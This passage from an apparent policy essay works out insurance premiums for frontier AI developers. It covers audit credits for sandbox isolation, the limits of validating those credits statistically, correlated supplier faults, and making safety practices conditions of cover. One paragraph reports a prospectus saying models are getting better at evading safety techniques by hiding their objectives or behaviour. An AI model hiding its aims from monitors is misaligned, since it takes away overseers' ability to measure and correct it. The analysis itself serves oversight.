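Each part's multiplier is 1 plus the debits minus the credit. It ranges from 0.8 to 1.1 for testing and from 1.0 to 1.3 for the main part, so the whole schedule stays within the nuclear rating factor's range of 0.8 to 1.3. A developer gets no credit for independent evaluation or for having a head of safety.

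### Allowing for mistaken passes

As with Gujarat's pollution audits, false passes reduce the credit that an insurer can justify:

credit = e × (p × s) ÷ (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

The variable e is how much the practice reduces expected losses, and p is the share of developers that have it. The audit passes a share s of the developers with the practice and a share f of those without it. The fraction is the share of passing developers that have the practice.

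Suppose isolation cuts expected testing losses by 20%, half of developers have it, and the audit passes 95% of those with it and 30% of those without. Out of 200 developers, 125 would pass, and 95 of those (76%) would have isolation. Passing would therefore justify a credit of about 15%, which is 76% of the 20% reduction.

| Developers with the practice | False passes among the rest | Passes that are true | Justified credit |
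|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | 76% | 15% |
| 50% | 5% | 95% | 19% |
| 25% | 30% | 51% | 10% |
| 25% | 5% | 86% | 17% |

A poor audit does most damage when few developers have the practice, which is also when an insurer most wants a large credit to encourage adoption. (The table assumes that the insurer's expenses and profit shrink along with expected losses. If they stayed fixed at 30% of the premium, the 15% credit would fall to about 11%.)

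The insurer also has to estimate f. With a handful of customers, ordinary rechecks would find too few false passes to do this. The insurer could arrange for a developer to leave some sandboxes open on purpose, then count how many the auditor misses. Brundage and colleagues recommend that insurers help pay for public assessments of auditors' work, and that governments set up a body that can revoke a bad auditor's accreditation.

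### Two premiums

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* reports that insurers said a few of them might cover a frontier developer's catastrophic risks up to a few hundred million dollars. The annual premium would be about 6% to 10% of the limit, compared with 0.05% to 0.5% typically for cyber insurance. The paper expects that developers would find no cover much past $500 million. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Anthropic's prospectus as warning that even the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

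Suppose two developers, Alder and Birch, each buy $250 million of cover at 8%. The manual premium for each is $20 million, of which $6 million is for testing. Alder passes the isolation audit and has no debits. Birch fails it, has never let outsiders test its filters and keeps no searchable records.

premium = b × (T × t + M × m)

T and M are the testing and main parts of the manual premium, and t and m are their multipliers. The balancing factor b makes the plan premium-neutral. Suppose the insurer has six customers of equal size, four like Alder and two like Birch. Their premiums before balancing total $123.2 million instead of $120 million, so b is 120 ÷ 123.2, or 0.974.

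| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Testing part | $6 million × 0.85 = $5.1 million | $6 million × 1.10 = $6.6 million |
| Main part | $14 million × 1.00 = $14.0 million | $14 million × 1.20 = $16.8 million |
| Total before balancing | $19.1 million | $23.4 million |
| Premium after balancing | $18.6 million | $22.8 million |

Neutrality is awkward with so few customers. If both developers like Birch caught up with Alder, all six would pay $20 million, and Alder would lose its whole saving even though its own practices hadn't changed. The insurer would also have to lower the manual premium, since the group had become safer.

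Alder's premium would also depend on its rivals' audits. If another developer lost its isolation credit and the insurer rebalanced immediately, Alder would pay $135,000 less. The insurer could fix b at renewal and carry any surplus or shortfall into the next year, so that developers would not benefit from each other's failures during the year.

Alder's isolation credit is worth about $73,000 a month. If a test run starts without a logged check when four months remain before renewal, Alder loses the credit from that day and owes roughly $290,000 for those months. A developer that hides a missed check should owe the full year's credit plus a penalty, because otherwise it would have little reason to report the missed check.

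### What the difference would pay for

Alder pays $4.2 million less per year than Birch. Published cost figures for these practices are lacking, so the costs here are assumptions, roughly the price of a few engineers, outside testers and computing time.

| Practice | Effect on yearly premium | Assumed yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Checking isolation before every run | $0.9 million | $1.5 million |
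| Having outsiders test the filters | $1.4 million | $1.0 million |
| Keeping searchable records and staff to act on them | $1.9 million | $3.0 million |

Only the outside tests reduce the premium by enough to cover their cost. Under the adoption condition, a developer would also check isolation if doing so saved it more than $0.6 million a year in uninsured costs, such as investigating a break-in and repairing its reputation. Savings that large seem likely after the incidents of 2026.

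These sums are trivial for the largest developers. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and had operating expenses of $17.5 billion (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). At that rate, it brings in $4.2 million in about 33 minutes. The three practices together would add less than 0.01% to its expenses.

A company of that size doesn't need a discount to afford these practices. If it neglects them, the more likely reasons are haste and inattention, and the premium is too small to change either. Losing an hour of sales would cost it more than the difference between Alder's and Birch's premiums. Raising the limit to $2 billion, at 10% a year, would increase that difference to $42 million, which is still less than six hours of Anthropic's revenue.

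### Why claims cannot validate the schedule

PCRB could compare Pennsylvania's credits with the losses of almost a million credited policies. An insurer of frontier developers will never have anything like that. Bosomprah (2013), in *Sample size calculation for multicentre efficacy trials of blood-stage malaria antigens*, gives a standard formula for the amount of observation needed to compare two rates:

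y = (z₁ + z₂)² × (λ₀ + λ₁) ÷ (λ₀ − λ₁)²

In a test of the schedule, y is the number of developer-years needed in each group, λ₀ is the yearly rate of serious losses among developers without the credited practice, and λ₁ is the rate among those with it. The constant z₁ is 1.96 for a test at the 5% level, in which a practice with no effect would appear to have one 5% of the time, and z₂ is 0.84 for 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting a real effect.

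If λ₀ is 1% and the practice cuts it by 20%, λ₁ is 0.8% and y is about 35,300 developer-years. Over that exposure, the comparison group would have about 353 serious losses and the credited group about 283. With three developers in each group, the test would take nearly 12,000 years. *Sample size calculations for skewed distributions* gives a formula based on logarithms that produces almost the same answer.

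A higher loss rate would help, but not enough. If 70% of the $20 million premium went to claims and each claim used the full limit, the loss rate would be 5.6% a year. Each group would then need 6,300 developer-years.

The problem is much easier when the harm is common, as in Bosomprah's example of a planned malaria vaccine trial. Researchers expected 30% of children at three of the four sites to fall ill within six months, so they needed only 1,840 children for a 90% chance of detecting a 30% reduction. Bosomprah points out that children who stay healthy provide almost no information about whether a vaccine works, so a trial of 6,000 children would still be small if only about 20 of the unvaccinated ones were likely to fall ill. Similarly, an insurer would learn very little about its credits from ten years without a catastrophe.

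The credit percentages would have to come from judgment. Trout proposes surveying experts to set a government's indemnity fees, and an insurer could ask the same experts how much isolation reduces losses from testing. Their answers would be a reasonable starting point, but the insurer shouldn't describe the resulting credit as actuarially proven.

### Testing the schedule on precursors

Substituting λ₁ = λ₀ × (1 − e) into the formula and multiplying by λ₀ gives the number of events needed in the comparison group:

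events = (z₁ + z₂)² × (2 − e) ÷ e²

Detecting a 20% reduction takes 353 events however often they occur, so counting frequent precursors saves a lot of time. If each developer in the comparison group logged 40 precursors a year, three developers would reach 353 in about three years.

For isolation, the insurer could test the automatic check within a single developer instead of comparing developers. The developer could switch on the check for a randomly chosen half of its sandboxes, and an auditor could then try to reach the internet from all of them. Suppose 2% of the unchecked sandboxes have an open connection and the check halves that rate. Detecting the difference would take about 47 open connections in the unchecked group, or about 2,400 sandboxes in each group, which is feasible for a company that runs thousands of evaluations.

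This experiment would show whether the check closes connections, but not how much less the insurer would pay in claims. Halving the number of open sandboxes might cut losses by far less than half if those still open contained the most capable models.

Repeated errors can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. If one faulty template opens ten sandboxes, the log records ten failures with a single cause. An insurer whose records all came in batches of ten would need about 3,530 failures instead of the 353 it would need if they were independent.

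Incidents may also become harder to detect. Nolan reports that Anthropic's prospectus describes models getting better at evading some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives or behaviour, and warns that this may reduce the company's ability to measure alignment. A falling incident count could then mean that monitors are missing more incidents. Open connections are a better measure in this respect, because an auditor can test for them without relying on the model's behaviour.

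### Failures that hit several developers at once

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* cites a guide for insurance regulators, which says that insurance works best with many similar customers whose losses are independent. There are few frontier developers, and they can share testing contractors, cloud providers and software libraries. A contractor that leaves one developer's exercises connected to the internet may do the same for others.

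Suppose each of the six developers has a 1% yearly chance of a loss that uses its full $250 million limit. If the losses are independent, two or more would occur in the same year about once in 700 years. Now suppose half of each developer's risk comes from a fault they all share. Average losses stay the same, but all six would claim together once in 200 years, for a total of $1.5 billion, which is more than 12 years of premiums.

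The schedule does little about faults that developers share. An insurer could give all six developers an isolation credit while they all rely on the same faulty product to isolate their tests. The insurer would need to record which suppliers each developer uses and limit its total exposure to any one supplier. Shared faults also weaken a comparison of claims, because six claims with one cause are closer to one observation than to six.

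### Making practices a condition of cover

An insurer could refuse to cover a developer that lacks an essential practice, instead of charging it more. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) describes both as ways for liability insurance to encourage safer behaviour. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* gives the example of requiring AI vendors to protect their systems against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that a model reads.

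A condition requires less evidence than a credit. The insurer must be confident that the practice is worth its cost, but it doesn't need to know whether the practice cuts losses by 10% or 20%. Where insurance is compulsory, a developer that fails to meet a condition also risks all of its revenue rather than $4.2 million.

Most frontier developers can still operate without this cover, so they can ignore its conditions. As a remedy, Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments buying AI should require frontier companies to have explicit cover for AI risks. CSIS argues that for many ordinary businesses, being unable to insure an activity amounts to a ban on it. It complains that insurers are using this power to exclude AI instead of setting standards under which they would cover it.

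Audit errors also do more harm when the insurer refuses cover instead of withholding a credit. An audit that passes 95% of developers with a practice wrongly fails the other 5%. If Alder is wrongly failed, it loses $0.9 million under the schedule, but it could have to stop work if it is refused cover and the law makes insurance compulsory. It might have no other insurer to turn to, since Trout expects the kind of mandate he favours to produce a single insurer, either a mutual or a pool that the government forces insurers to join. He calls halting AI development for lack of cover a pyrrhic victory. A developer should therefore have time to repair a fault and, as Brundage and colleagues recommend for audits, a formal chance to correct factual mistakes.

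Refusing to pay a claim after an accident would be a worse way to enforce a condition, because the people harmed could go uncompensated. The policy could instead require the insurer to pay them and then recover the money from the developer.

The three practices that carry debits work well as conditions of cover, because basic controls on weights, tested filters and searchable records are minimum standards. Isolation works better as a credit for now, because a single careless configuration can break it, and an insurer can withdraw a credit of $73,000 a month far more readily than it can shut a company down. Under this arrangement, Birch would have to fix its filters and records to get any cover, and the price schedule would shrink to one credit worth about $0.9 million a year.
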